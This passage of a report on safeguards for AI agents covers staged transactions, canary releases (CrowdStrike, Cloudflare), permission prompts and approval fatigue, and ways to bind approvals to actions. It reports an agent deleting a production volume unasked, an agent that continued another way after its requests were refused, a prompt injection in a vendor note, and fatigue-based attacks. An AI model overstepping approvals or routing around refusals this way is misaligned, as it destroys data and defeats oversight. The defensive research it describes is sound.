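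Li and colleagues tested MemTX with five models on 90 cases, 60 with a trap and 30 harmless. MemTX had the highest success rate with four models, between 81% and 96%. With GPT-5.5 it scored 75.6%, about the same as the best alternative at 77.8%. In a separate test with 24 refund decisions, it was the only system that caused no harm with any model. A reimplementation of Cordon acted on a wrong value in half the decisions with four models and in 29% with the fifth. That comparison favours MemTX, because Li and colleagues designed the cases around faulty memory, which Cordon was not built to handle.

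The gate also contributed little to the good results. Removing it made no visible difference on the 90 cases, though it mattered for one group of four in a harder set of 56. These tests used only the weaker form of the gate. When the researchers applied the strictest risk class to everything, and no notes in memory yet counted as safe to act on, the agents solved 13 to 17 fewer of the 56 harder cases. Once the notes had passed the checks, applying the strictest class made little difference, except with the weakest model.

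Any system that relies on lineage can fail when its record doesn't show where information came from. In some of the harder cases, an agent copied private information into a shared summary and then acted on it. Every model failed all of these cases with every system, including MemTX. GPT-5.5 wrote the summary without declaring where the information came from, so MemTX had no connection to check. Cordon's record could have a similar gap if an agent reads a secret and rewords it. Assuming that everything the agent has read influences everything it writes would close the gap but also block many harmless messages.

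### What the agent receives while an effect waits

The main difficulty with staging is that a later step may need the result of an action that is still being held back. An agent arranging a trip might book a hotel and then give the booking number to a taxi company. If the booking is still in an outbox, the hotel hasn't issued a number. A model that has to include one in the taxi request anyway may invent it.

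The three systems handle this differently.

| System and action | What happens | What the agent receives |
|---|---|---|
| Cordon, local file change | Runs on the shadow copy | The result from the copy |
| Cordon, outward effect | Waits in the outbox | Not specified by Chen and colleagues |
| Atomix, reversible action such as a refundable booking | Runs at once | The provider's real confirmation |
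| Atomix, local change that it can postpone | Waits for the commit | A notice that the change is staged |
| Atomix, irreversible action such as an email | Waits for the commit | A notice that the action is queued |
| MemTX, irreversible action while a belief is pending | Does not run | A refusal with the reason |

Mohammadi and colleagues use a similar trip as their example. The agent books the hotel, flight and car immediately and gets real confirmation numbers, while Atomix holds back the confirmation email. If the flight falls through, Atomix cancels the other bookings and discards the email. In effect, it holds back only what it can't undo and relies on compensating actions, such as these cancellations, for the rest. However, the hotel has already received the booking and may charge a cancellation fee.

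Holding back an irreversible action stops the task when a later step needs its result, as when an agent has to buy a non-refundable ticket and pass on its number. Letting the purchase go through gives up the protection. A better solution is for the tool to split the action into a "try" call, which reserves the seat and returns a number, and a later call that confirms or cancels the reservation. Software engineers call this pattern try-confirm-cancel. The agent gets a real number while the airline can still release the seat, but the airline has to support the pattern.

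Without such a tool, the harness can split the task at the purchase. It would validate and commit everything up to and including the purchase, then start a new transaction with the real ticket number. But the validation can't account for later steps, so the agent might find that every hotel in the city is full after the ticket has been bought.

Shorter transactions suit work that stays mostly inside the agent's own workspace. *Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, 2026) describes a data analysis agent that commits or retries after each round of exploring the data, running code and validating the result. When a round fails, the system discards its files and keeps the attempt out of the agent's memory, so later rounds don't build on it. The researchers report a 10.6% improvement over existing agents in preliminary tests. Those tests measured how well the agents analysed data, so they provide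 little evidence about preventing harm.

A notice that an action is queued must also be clear, because a model that mistakes it for success may tell a customer that her refund has gone through when the transaction could still abort. Cordon helps here by holding the final reply along with everything else, so the customer hears nothing until the outcome is known. MemTX's refusal is harder to misunderstand, but the agent can't continue with any step that depends on the action.

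### CrowdStrike: one file, eight million computers

If validation misses a fault, a commit releases all the held effects at once. Engineers limit the damage with a canary release, which applies a change to a small part of a system first and extends it further only if that part keeps working properly. This reduces the blast radius, which is everything a single action can damage. Two large failures show why this matters, though neither involved an agent.

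CrowdStrike makes security software called Falcon, part of which runs so deep inside Windows that a fault can crash the whole computer. CrowdStrike regularly sends Falcon configuration files that describe new kinds of attack. One type of description had 21 fields in its formal definition, but Falcon's code supplied only 20 values. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), several rounds of testing missed this mismatch. The test files and the first few real updates had a wildcard, which matches anything, in the 21st field, so the missing value caused no trouble.

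On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent out a file that needed the 21st value. Its validator accepted the file because the definition specified 21 values. When Falcon tried to read the 21st, it read past the end of its list and crashed Windows. More than 8 million computers went into reboot loops, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*. Ten days later, about 99% of the Windows machines running Falcon were back online.

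The validator had the same weakness as a schema check for an agent's tool. It could confirm that the file matched the definition, but not that the definition matched the software that would use the file.

CrowdStrike corrected the number of values and added a check that stops Falcon from reading past the end of the list. It also began testing every field without a wildcard and every new file before release. These changes address this fault and similar ones, and CrowdStrike's new release process could also limit faults that nobody has anticipated. A file now goes to a canary group, then to larger groups in stages. At each stage, the company waits and collects data before continuing, and it can roll the file back if something goes wrong. Customers can also choose when and where they receive these updates.

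A canary release would probably have worked well in July 2024. Computers crashed the next time Windows notified Falcon of a certain kind of communication between programs, so the first group would have failed soon after receiving the file. Those computers would still have needed repair, but far fewer would have been affected. The disadvantage is that customers in the last group now wait longer for protection, and CrowdStrike designed these files for a rapid response to new attacks.

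The earlier updates show how a trial can give false reassurance. They ran without trouble on customers' computers only because none of them used the 21st field. A canary group has to receive the actual change and use the part that might fail.

### Cloudflare: a fault that looked different on older software

Cloudflare carries internet traffic for many websites. Its Bot Management system uses a learned model to classify requests as coming from a person or a program, and the model depends on a "feature file" that lists the characteristics it uses. On 18 November 2025, a change to a database's permissions caused the database to write multiple entries into this file, doubling its size (Cloudflare, 2025).

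The file then spread to every machine in the network, according to a passage from the company's post-mortem that Willison (2025) reproduces. The file now exceeded a size limit in the software on those machines, so the software failed. Visitors to the websites of Cloudflare's customers received error pages. ThousandEyes (2025), a company that monitors internet services, found that a significant share of the Cloudflare-dependent services it tracked were returning errors within minutes.

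Enforcing a size limit before the file left the database side would have stopped it. A canary release would also have caught the crashes, since they happened quickly and were easy to see. But some of Cloudflare's network ran an older version of the software. According to Stas in Ops (2025), an engineering blog that summarises the post-mortem, the older version didn't crash but gave every request a bot score of 0. A canary group running that version could have looked healthy to anyone counting only crashes, while websites that relied on the score received a meaningless one. Someone would have had to monitor the scores to detect this.

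An agent can also fail silently. A tool can report success for each of the first 50 actions in a batch even when all 50 are wrong. Evidence that the actions worked has to come from their effects, such as a customer's reply or a comparison with the original order, not from the agent's own report.

### Which agent actions can start small?

An action suits gradual release if it has many similar targets, problems show up soon enough in the first few, and the harness can stop before reaching the rest.

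| Action | Possible first batch | What might reveal a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Change a setting on 500 servers | Five servers | Crashes or slower responses |
| Email 10,000 customers | 50 customers | Complaints or bounced messages |
| Reprice 2,000 products | 20 products | Unusual orders or a comparison with the price list |
| Delete old files from 300 projects | Three projects | A missing file, perhaps months later |
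| Refund one payment | None | |
| Delete one database volume | None | |
| Post one message containing a secret | None | |

The size of the first batch matters most when a fault affects only some of the targets. If a fault affects a share *p* of them and the harness picks *k* at random, the chance that the batch includes at least one is approximately

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a fault affects 1% of customers, a batch of 100 has about a 63% chance of including at least one affected customer, and a batch of 300 about 95%. Someone still has to notice the fault. A batch of similar customers can also miss a fault that affects only another group, so the first names on an alphabetical list are a poor choice.

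The first targets of a staged release may still suffer permanent damage. If the first 50 emails disclose private information, stopping the other 9,950 doesn't help those 50 people. Deleting files in batches has a different weakness, because the owner of a missing file may not look for it until the agent has deleted the rest.

An outbox would be a convenient place to control a gradual release. The harness could validate 10,000 emails together, send 50, wait for complaints and then decide whether to send the rest. None of the experiments with Cordon, Atomix or MemTX tested this. The failures at CrowdStrike and Cloudflare support the idea, but they don't show how much damage a canary release would prevent when agents take the actions.

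Splitting a single payment is a poor substitute. The shop's agent could refund $1 before sending the other $79, but the $1 would go through to the wrong J. Martin just as the full $80 would. The agent would discover the mistake only if it waited for the right customer to confirm that she had received the $1 before sending the rest.

Disconnecting a single volume is better than deleting it, if the host allows someone to disconnect it without erasing it. If the agent at PocketOS had disconnected the production volume and waited, the booking software would have stopped working while the data still existed, and someone could have reconnected the volume.

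## Does asking a person to confirm stop wrong actions?

The agent deleted PocketOS's production volume without asking anyone to approve it. A permission prompt, which requires a person to approve one action before it runs, would have given someone the chance to refuse. It can also make use of the user's knowledge of what they want, which automatic checks lack.

Asking a user to confirm an action helps only if they read and understand the confirmation prompt. In the experiments so far, people often approved actions they should have refused, though they did better under some conditions.

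### One dangerous command in a permission prompt

The largest experiment comes from Anthropic, which used it to justify making "auto mode" the default for new sessions of its coding agent, Claude Code, on individual and team plans in August 2026. In this mode, an automated classifier reviews each tool call in place of the user and labels it safe or dangerous.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which the company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not what was being measured. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so nothing dangerous could run.

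Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) blocked the command. The other 910 approved it, which gives a false-negative rate (the share of dangerous actions that a check lets through) of 86.4%.

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. This looks like approval fatigue, the decline in a person's scrutiny as permission prompts accumulate. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people. If people who clicked quickly were more likely to reach 50 prompts, that would explain part of the drop. Fatigue also can't explain most of the failures, because testers let through about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session.

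The testers had little to lose, since the files in the test environment weren't anyone's real data. Someone looking after a live database might read more carefully. But people usually take more care when they know they are being evaluated, and the command was meant to be easy to spot, unlike a refund to the wrong J. Martin, which looks like any other refund.

Anthropic also sells the product that contains the classifier, so it had a commercial reason to want people to do badly. Its post doesn't show the commands or how many different ones there were. The 13.6% figure is good evidence that people can miss an obvious danger most of the time, but it doesn't estimate how often developers miss dangers in their own work.

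### What the person added to the classifier

Anthropic ran the classifier on the same 1,053 commands, and it blocked 937 (89.0%). People had approved 800 of those and blocked the other 137. Of the 116 commands the classifier allowed, people had blocked six.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
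| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If a person and the classifier had both reviewed every command, and either could have stopped it, they would have caught 943 of 1,053, or 89.6%. That is about half a percentage point more than the classifier alone.

Two checks that made their mistakes independently would have done slightly better:

1 − (1 − 0.136) × (1 − 0.890) ≈ 0.905, or 90.5%.

The one-point gap matters because it comes from the commands that the classifier missed, where a second check is most important. If people's errors had been independent of the classifier's, people would have caught about 16 of the 116 missed commands, but they caught six. They blocked 14.6% of the commands that the classifier also blocked, but only 5.2% of those it allowed. The most likely reason is that the commands the classifier misses tend to look harmless to people too. However, if the 116 misses were repeats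 of only a few commands, this pattern could depend heavily on which commands Anthropic chose.

The experiment probably understates what an owner could add, because the testers had no information about the environment beyond what the classifier had. An engineer at PocketOS, by contrast, might have known what the volume held.

The study also measured only one kind of mistake, letting harmful commands through. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the classifier or the testers blocked in the study. A check that blocked everything would have caught all 1,053 harmful commands, but it would also have made the agent useless.

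Anthropic's data from real use agree with the experiment but are weaker evidence. The company examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model judged how serious any harm was and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

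### Why people reject plans but approve commands

In everyday use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents. Anthropic takes the 97% as a sign that many users approve prompts without reading them.

A high approval rate alone doesn't show that reviewers are inattentive. Most commands are routine, such as running a set of tests, and a careful person would approve nearly all of them. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%. A rate of 97% is therefore compatible with both careful and inattentive review. The experiment is better evidence of inattention because the right answer there was to refuse.

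Rejecting a plan also serves a different purpose from rejecting a command. Someone who rejects a plan may want a different approach or a smaller change, and the agent can revise the plan before doing any work, whereas rejecting a command interrupts a task already under way. Users therefore did not necessarily find anything dangerous in the 39% of plans they rejected, and Anthropic reports no test in which it hid a dangerous step in a plan.

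The number of requests may also contribute. A developer may face dozens or hundreds of permission prompts in a day, but far fewer plans. The fall from 17% to 5% fits this explanation, but the rate was already low at the start, so the number of requests can't be the only cause. Plans may also be easier to judge because they describe the work in terms of what the user wants, while a developer first has to work out what a command does.

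Approving an agent's plan does not replace approving a dangerous action. At PocketOS, the agent found the credential mismatch during another task, so a plan written at the start would probably not have mentioned deleting a volume. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as an accurate guide to what it would do.

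The 97% also excludes actions that never triggered a prompt. According to Anthropic, 62% of users have at some point turned prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed.

### What practitioners say about their own approvals

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners who use agents and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third also said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee felt that reviewing everything defeated the point of being faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

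Many respondents said they save their attention for the requests that matter. While 76.6% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, 63.6% said they do so when a request is unexpected. Nearly a quarter said they would never let an agent delete anything.

If people did this reliably, the dangerous command in Anthropic's experiment should have stood out, and mostly it didn't. The two studies involved different people, and the survey's volunteers may care about permissions more than most developers do. But survey answers reflect what people believe about their habits, so a designer who relied on them would probably overestimate how much protection a prompt gives.

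Interviewees mentioned time pressure as often as tiredness. One practitioner with three hours to deliver a piece of work said they read nothing, tested the result and shipped it. Salerno and colleagues therefore argue that software shouldn't treat repeated approvals as a preference. If it did, a rushed user's clicks would count as a preference for fewer questions about deletion.

Practitioners also consider whether they could reverse an action, and the researchers suggest that prompts should show whether an action can be reversed and how to recover from it. This information would have to be right. If a prompt at PocketOS had listed the volume's backups as the means of recovery, it would have encouraged the user to approve a deletion that also removed the backups.

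Even a refusal may not stop a wrong action. One interviewee refused several requests while debugging, and the agent then stopped asking and continued another way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new method respected the limits they had tried to set. Salerno and colleagues propose letting people specify whether they are refusing one command or ruling out a whole approach.

### When more prompts make an agent less safe

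If attention is limited, a harmless request can use up what a dangerous one needs. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models this with a guard that gives each action a risk score and either lets it run or escalates it, which means asking a person. The chance that the person judges a request correctly depends on ℓ, the number of requests so far:

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)).

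C is the person's capacity, the number of requests they can review before their attention starts to slip. With C = 25, they catch every dangerous action among the first 25 requests. Their chance of catching one falls to 60% by the 45th request and 20% by the 65th, where it stays.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that an agent takes 100 actions, 10 of them dangerous, and that the dangerous ones are evenly spaced among the requests. The guard is imperfect, so when it escalates fewer actions, more dangerous ones run without a person reviewing them.

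| Requests the person sees | Dangerous actions among them | Dangerous actions the person catches, on average | Dangerous actions that run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| 40 | 8 | 7.4 | 2.6 |
| 100 | 10 | 5.2 | 4.8 |

Nearly twice as many dangerous actions run when the person sees all 100 requests as when they see 40, because reviewing every request tires them. Showing them only 10 leaves too many decisions to the guard.

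Turan applied the model to 125 coding actions that were chosen to be hard to judge. A language model supplied most of the risk scores. For a reviewer with a capacity of 25, the best setting escalated 64% of the actions and let 42% of the dangerous ones through, compared with 57% when every action was escalated. For a reviewer with a capacity of 50, the best setting escalated 72% of the actions and let 22% of the dangerous ones through, compared with 39% when every action was escalated.

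No people took part in this. The result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire in this way, as Turan acknowledges. The assumed reviewer also starts out perfect, while Anthropic's testers were far from perfect. If the person in the example caught 17% of the dangerous actions in the first 50 requests and 5% after that, they would catch about 1.4 when shown 40 requests and 1.1 when shown all 100. Asking less often would still be better, but between eight and nine of the 10 dangerous actions would run either way, so reducing the number of prompts would achieve little by itself for reviewers this inattentive.

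Fatigue also helps attackers. In another of Turan's simulations, an attacker hides one malicious action behind a stream of harmless ones. When the guard escalated 88% of routine actions, 50 harmless actions were enough to get the malicious one approved 40% of the time. When it escalated 26%, the attack failed until the attacker had added about 100, so a patient attacker could still succeed.

Deciding which actions should require confirmation is difficult. Turan had a language model label the 125 actions in the role of three different reviewers. Their agreement was 0.52, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. The "pragmatic" reviewer called 87 of the actions safe, while the "cautious" one called 45 safe. Human reviewers might agree more or less than this.

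### Fewer prompts did not make people stricter

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested three ways of asking for permission on 113 people who did not work in software. Each supervised a simulated agent through the same day of email, travel and purchases. The agent proposed 18 actions. Seven, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or permanently deleting an old work timesheet, went beyond what the user had asked for.

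| Who decides | Average number of prompts | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The person, for every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| A model, which passes doubtful actions to the person | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| Rules that the person wrote in advance | 10.9 | 39.6% |

The model passed all seven unrequested actions to the person and removed only routine ones. People who saw this shorter list approved 46.1% of the unrequested actions, compared with 40.3% for people who saw everything. This suggests that a shorter list doesn't make people more careful when they aren't tired. It isn't evidence against fatigue, because eighteen prompts are probably too few to tire anyone.

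In the group with rules, each person chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which postponed most decisions until the agent acted. They then approved 133 of the 199 unrequested actions they were asked about. In this group, 58.6% of those asked about deleting the timesheet approved it, compared with 35.3% of people who were prompted for every action.

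Part of that difference is because people who had chosen "never" for deletion didn't see the prompt, which left a more permissive group to answer it. This can't explain the whole difference, since the group as a whole blocked fewer unrequested actions in total. Perhaps people who have written rules feel they have already dealt with the risk, but the study didn't test this. The "never" rules worked as intended and blocked 31 actions without a prompt.

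The figures overstate how often people made a mistake, because people sometimes want an action they didn't request. Someone who didn't ask for $12 travel insurance may welcome the suggestion, and 88.2% of the people who saw every prompt approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight.

People who saw every prompt still blocked a much larger share than Anthropic's testers did. The descriptions were in plain language, the sessions were short, and more than a third of the proposals went beyond the task. Any of these could explain the difference.

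### Showing the consequence of an action

In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) varied only what the approval screen showed. In their main example, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. A malicious instruction in a vendor's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file. The agent then asks to send the file, `report.csv`, to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so a normal approval prompt gives no reason to refuse.

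The researchers recruited 80 unpaid volunteers and assigned 20 to each of four screens. Everyone judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact arguments of the call as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The arguments, the user's original instruction and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
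| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The consequence screen shows the user's restriction, word for word, and the exact transfer. It also shows, above the buttons, that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor, with a link to the recorded events that support this. The person decides whether the transfer breaks the restriction.

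Most of the improvement came from giving people more information, which cut unsafe approvals from 55.0% to 32.5%. Reorganising that information into the consequence screen reduced them by a further 7.9 points after statistical adjustment, but this benefit is less certain because the 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved seven of 30 unsafe requests with either screen.

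Volunteers who know that something may be wrong, and who see an unsafe request half the time, are likely to check more carefully than developers who rarely see one. The researchers also didn't test what happens when the stated consequence is wrong. A confident error there could mislead people more than no statement would.

Consequence screens are better than short descriptions, but they take longer to read. At the median times, someone with 100 prompts a day would spend about 55 minutes on consequence screens, compared with about 27 on short descriptions. That would be hard to sustain for routine commands, but the extra time is reasonable for a handful of serious ones.

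A consequence screen could improve the uninformative prompts in some of the 290 file-damage reports. It could also help with the refund to the wrong J. Martin by showing that the card belongs to a customer who hasn't complained about anything. But software that can match complaints to accounts could also refuse the payment without asking anyone.

Hossain and colleagues similarly found that when the monitor that supplies the facts for the screen blocked actions by itself, the number of malicious runs in which unsafe actions took effect fell from 52 to six out of 120 with one agent, and from 58 to seven with another. Each agent also completed four fewer legitimate tasks out of 120. The researchers suggest asking people to decide only the cases that the monitor can't.

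### What official guidance asks of the overseer

The EU's AI Act requires developers to design "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them, according to the European Commission's *Article 14* page. This legal category would probably not include an ordinary coding agent. Mitchell and colleagues summarise the requirements as saying that overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, interpret the system's output, intervene, and override or reverse what it does.

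Under Article 14, overseers must also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system. Approval fatigue overlaps with this bias but comes from having too many requests to read. A reviewer can know about automation bias and still stop reading at the 60th prompt. Article 14 doesn't mention fatigue or limit how many decisions one person should have to make.

It is also unclear how to show that oversight works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that it is hard to set clear standards for when oversight is effective or when an overseer has recognised their own bias. Mitchell and colleagues object that governance frameworks list what overseers must do but include little on whether a person could realistically do it at every decision. A company could give its reviewers all the powers in Article 14, and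 they could still approve most of the dangerous commands.

*Article 14* sets a stricter rule for systems that identify people from biometric data such as their faces. It generally forbids acting on a match until at least two competent people have verified it separately, with exceptions in areas such as law enforcement and border control. Two inattentive reviewers could still miss most errors. If each caught 13.6% of dangerous commands and their mistakes were independent, together they would catch about 25%.

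In its 2026 framework specifically for AI agents, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) tells organisations to define checkpoints that need human approval, such as before high-stakes or irreversible actions, and to audit regularly whether human oversight remains effective. The launch statement from the Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI), *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, also warns of automation bias.

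The advice to audit is more useful for approval fatigue, because an audit can reveal that reviewers have stopped reading, whatever the reason. An organisation could use Anthropic's method for this, occasionally putting a harmless imitation of a dangerous request into the queue and recording how many reviewers refuse it.

Mitchell and colleagues propose that organisations rotate reviewers, add deliberate pauses before important decisions, and train reviewers to recognise fatigue. They base these proposals on research into other kinds of automation and don't test them on agents. They also warn that people who delegate a task for long enough may lose the skill to judge it.

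### Why keep a person for rare, high-stakes actions?

A reviewer who misses most dangers can still be worth asking if the possible loss is large enough. Let p be the chance that an action is wrong, q the chance that the person would catch it, L the loss if it runs, and c the cost of the interruption. The prompt is worth showing if

p × q × L > c.

Suppose one deletion in 1,000 is wrong and the person catches 13.6% of the wrong ones. If a wrong deletion costs $100,000, each prompt saves $13.60 on average, far more than half a minute of an engineer's time costs. If a wrong file edit costs $5 to undo, each prompt saves less than a tenth of a cent at the same rates. These figures don't count the attention each prompt takes from later ones, which is another reason not to ask about the file edit.

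Irreversible actions are rare enough to make this practical. In an earlier analysis, Anthropic classed 0.8% of tool calls as irreversible, so an agent that made 1,000 calls in a day would need about eight prompts. The reviewer would need four to five minutes to read eight consequence screens, and would see far fewer than the 50 prompts at which Anthropic's testers did worst.

People can also tell, to some extent, which actions they asked for. Participants in Yan's study who were asked to confirm every action approved 94.1% of the actions the task required but 40.3% of the unrequested ones, a distinction no schema or version check could have made.

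Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. In one experiment, testers added only six catches to the classifier's 937, but the classifier let 116 dangerous commands through. An owner who knows the system and has time to read may do better than a tester on the 50th prompt. The case for this kind of review rests partly on inference, because none of these studies directly tested people who see only rare, serious requests about their own data.

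The organisation has to decide in advance which actions need approval, including deletions typed into a shell. The approval must apply to the exact action that then runs. The reviewer should preferably be someone other than the user who is in a hurry to finish, as in the peer review Amazon introduced for production access after the Kiro incident.

A prompt of this kind at PocketOS would have listed the production volume, the booking service that used it and the backups that would be deleted with it. An engineer who had asked only for a routine staging task would have had good reason to refuse.

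## How can an approval be tied to the action that runs?

A permission prompt describes an action before a tool carries it out. If the action that runs differs from the description, even a careful reviewer can approve something they never saw.

Suppose an engineer approves the command `bash cleanup.sh`, which runs the instructions in the file `cleanup.sh`. The approval prompt doesn't show those instructions, so the engineer has authorised whatever the file contains, including anything the agent adds before the command runs. Even if the script stays the same, it may delete a folder that was empty when the engineer approved the command but now contains a colleague's files. And if the connection drops, the harness may run the command again under the same approval.

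Hossain and colleagues note that security research has shown that the action a user approves can differ from the one that runs. Their system fills in the tool, file and recipient on the approval screen from a trusted record, not from the agent's description, and an approval covers only the arguments the person reviewed.

A file can keep its name while its contents change. An approval to send `report.csv` is safer if it also covers a hash of the file, a short code computed from the contents. Any edit changes the hash, so the harness can refuse to send a different version. A hash would also tie an approval to the exact contents of `cleanup.sh`, but someone would still have to read the script, and a script that downloads further instructions could do something different each time it runs.

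### Running the plan that someone reviewed

Terraform, a program from the company HashiCorp that sets up and changes cloud infrastructure, can save the list of changes from a dry run and later make exactly those changes. An engineer describes the servers and databases they want in a configuration, and Terraform keeps its own record of what exists, called the state. The process has four steps:

1. The command `terraform plan -out=change1` works out what has to change to match the configuration and saves the list in a file called `change1`. The infrastructure stays as it was.
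2. A person reads the list, which might show that Terraform would add two servers and delete a database.
3. The command `terraform apply change1` checks whether the state is still the one on which Terraform based the plan.
4. If it is, Terraform makes the changes. If not, it refuses with the error "Saved plan is stale".

According to HashiCorp, Terraform performs only the changes listed in the saved plan. So if the agent edits the configuration after the review, the edit doesn't affect this run.

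*Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"*, a thread on HashiCorp's forum, explains how Terraform detects a stale plan. Each copy of the state has a "lineage", an identifier that stays the same throughout a series of copies, and a "serial", a number that rises with each new copy. The plan file includes both, and Terraform accepts the plan only if

lineage(plan) = lineage(now) and serial(plan) = serial(now).

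Like other version checks, this one can refuse a plan when nothing relevant has changed. The user who started the thread, kansberry, ran two workflows at once that shared part of their configuration. The first made no changes to the shared part, but it updated the time stamp on the state file, and Terraform then treated the other workflow's plan as stale.

The check can also miss a real change, because it compares only Terraform's records. If an engineer deletes a server in the cloud provider's dashboard, the serial stays the same until Terraform next updates its state.

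When Terraform refuses a stale plan, it doesn't show what has changed. In *Showing what has changed on stale plan*, another forum thread, a user whose plan had gone stale after a couple of days asked how to see the changes. The reply was that Terraform can't directly compare two plans, but the user could save the old plan and a new one as text and compare them. Someone has to review the new plan before it runs, because an agent that responds to the error by making a new plan and applying it at once would remove the protection.

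Dry runs also need a tool that can predict its own effects. An ordinary shell script has no equivalent of `terraform plan`.

### Paying once when a request runs twice

A saved plan ties an approval to a list of changes, but an approved payment could still be made twice. Suppose a member of staff at the online shop approves a $500 payment to a courier, and the harness sends the request but receives no reply. The request may never have arrived, leaving the courier unpaid, or it may have arrived and only the reply was lost. The harness can't distinguish these cases, and in the second, sending the request again would pay the courier twice.

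An idempotency key prevents a retry from making the same payment twice. It is a unique string that identifies the intended payment, and the harness sends it with every attempt. Stripe's *Idempotent requests* explains that Stripe saves the result of the first request with a given key and returns it for any later request with the same key.

| Event | Without a key | With the key `courier-2210` |
|---|---|---|
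| First request arrives | Service pays $500 | Service pays $500 and saves the result under the key |
| Connection drops | Harness gets no reply | Harness gets no reply |
| Harness tries again | Service pays another $500 | Service finds the key and returns the saved result |
| Total paid | $1,000 | $500 |

If the first request had never arrived, the retry would have been the first with that key, and the service would have paid as normal. The harness can therefore retry without knowing what went wrong. Adyen, another payment company, gives the same guarantee in *API idempotency* for a payment that the client resends after a timeout.

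The key works best if the harness creates it at the moment of approval and stores it outside the agent's conversation. The harness can then find the same key after a crash, even if it restarts the agent from an old copy of the conversation. If the model makes up a new key for each attempt, the service will treat each attempt as a separate payment.

A key can also tie the approval to the amount. Lead Bank returns an error if a second request has the same key but different parameters, so an agent couldn't reuse the key from a $500 payment to send $5,000. But the bank recognises a repeated key for only 48 hours. Open Fabric's *Idempotency*, the guide to another payment service, gives a limit of 24 hours, after which the same request creates a new transaction. With either service, an agent that stopped on Friday and resumed on Monday could pay the courier twice.

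Stripe saves the first result for each idempotency key even if it is a server error, so a retry with the same key returns the same error. An agent might respond by retrying with a new key, which could send the payment twice if the first request had gone through. The agent should look up the payment before it creates a new key.

These measures don't check whether the payment is correct. An idempotency key would have prevented a duplicate refund, but the money would still have gone to the wrong J. Martin.

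### What a shopper signs

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open standard created by Google, ties a payment to a specific purchase through digitally signed records called mandates. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. Others can check it with a matching public key, and if anyone has altered the record since it was signed, the signature fails the check.

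AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines two mandates. The Checkout Mandate covers what the shopper is buying, and the merchant verifies it. The Payment Mandate covers the amount, the payee and the card or account. The credential provider, which is typically the shopper's digital wallet, verifies it, as do the merchant's payment processor and, where one is involved, the card network. (Older descriptions, such as one from PayPal, use the terms "Cart Mandate" and "Intent Mandate".)

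When the shopper is present, a purchase works like this:

1. The agent fills a cart, and the merchant returns a signed checkout that lists the items and the price.
2. The agent passes the details to a "trusted surface", a screen run by ordinary software with no language model involved.
3. The shopper sees the exact purchase on that screen and confirms it, for instance with a fingerprint. The trusted surface then produces the two signed mandates.
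4. The wallet verifies the Payment Mandate and releases a payment token.
5. The merchant verifies that the Checkout Mandate matches the current cart, and the payment processor verifies that the token is for this checkout.

A hash of the merchant's checkout links the two mandates. The Payment Mandate identifies the purchase by

transaction_id = H(checkout),

where H is the hash function. If the merchant raised the price from $199 to $249 after the shopper had approved, the new checkout would have a different hash and the old mandates would not fit it.

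In one version of the scheme, the company that provides the agent holds the signing key and signs on the shopper's behalf after getting their consent. Merchants and wallets then have to trust that company to get consent before it signs.

### Buying while the shopper is away

If a shopper wants an agent to buy something later, for example when the price drops, the shopper signs "open" mandates, which set limits instead of naming one final purchase. The mandates also include the agent's public key, so that no other agent can use them. When the agent finds a suitable purchase, it signs "closed" mandates for that purchase with its own key. The merchant and the wallet receive both sets and verify that the purchase is within the limits. They must reject it if there is a limit they don't recognise.

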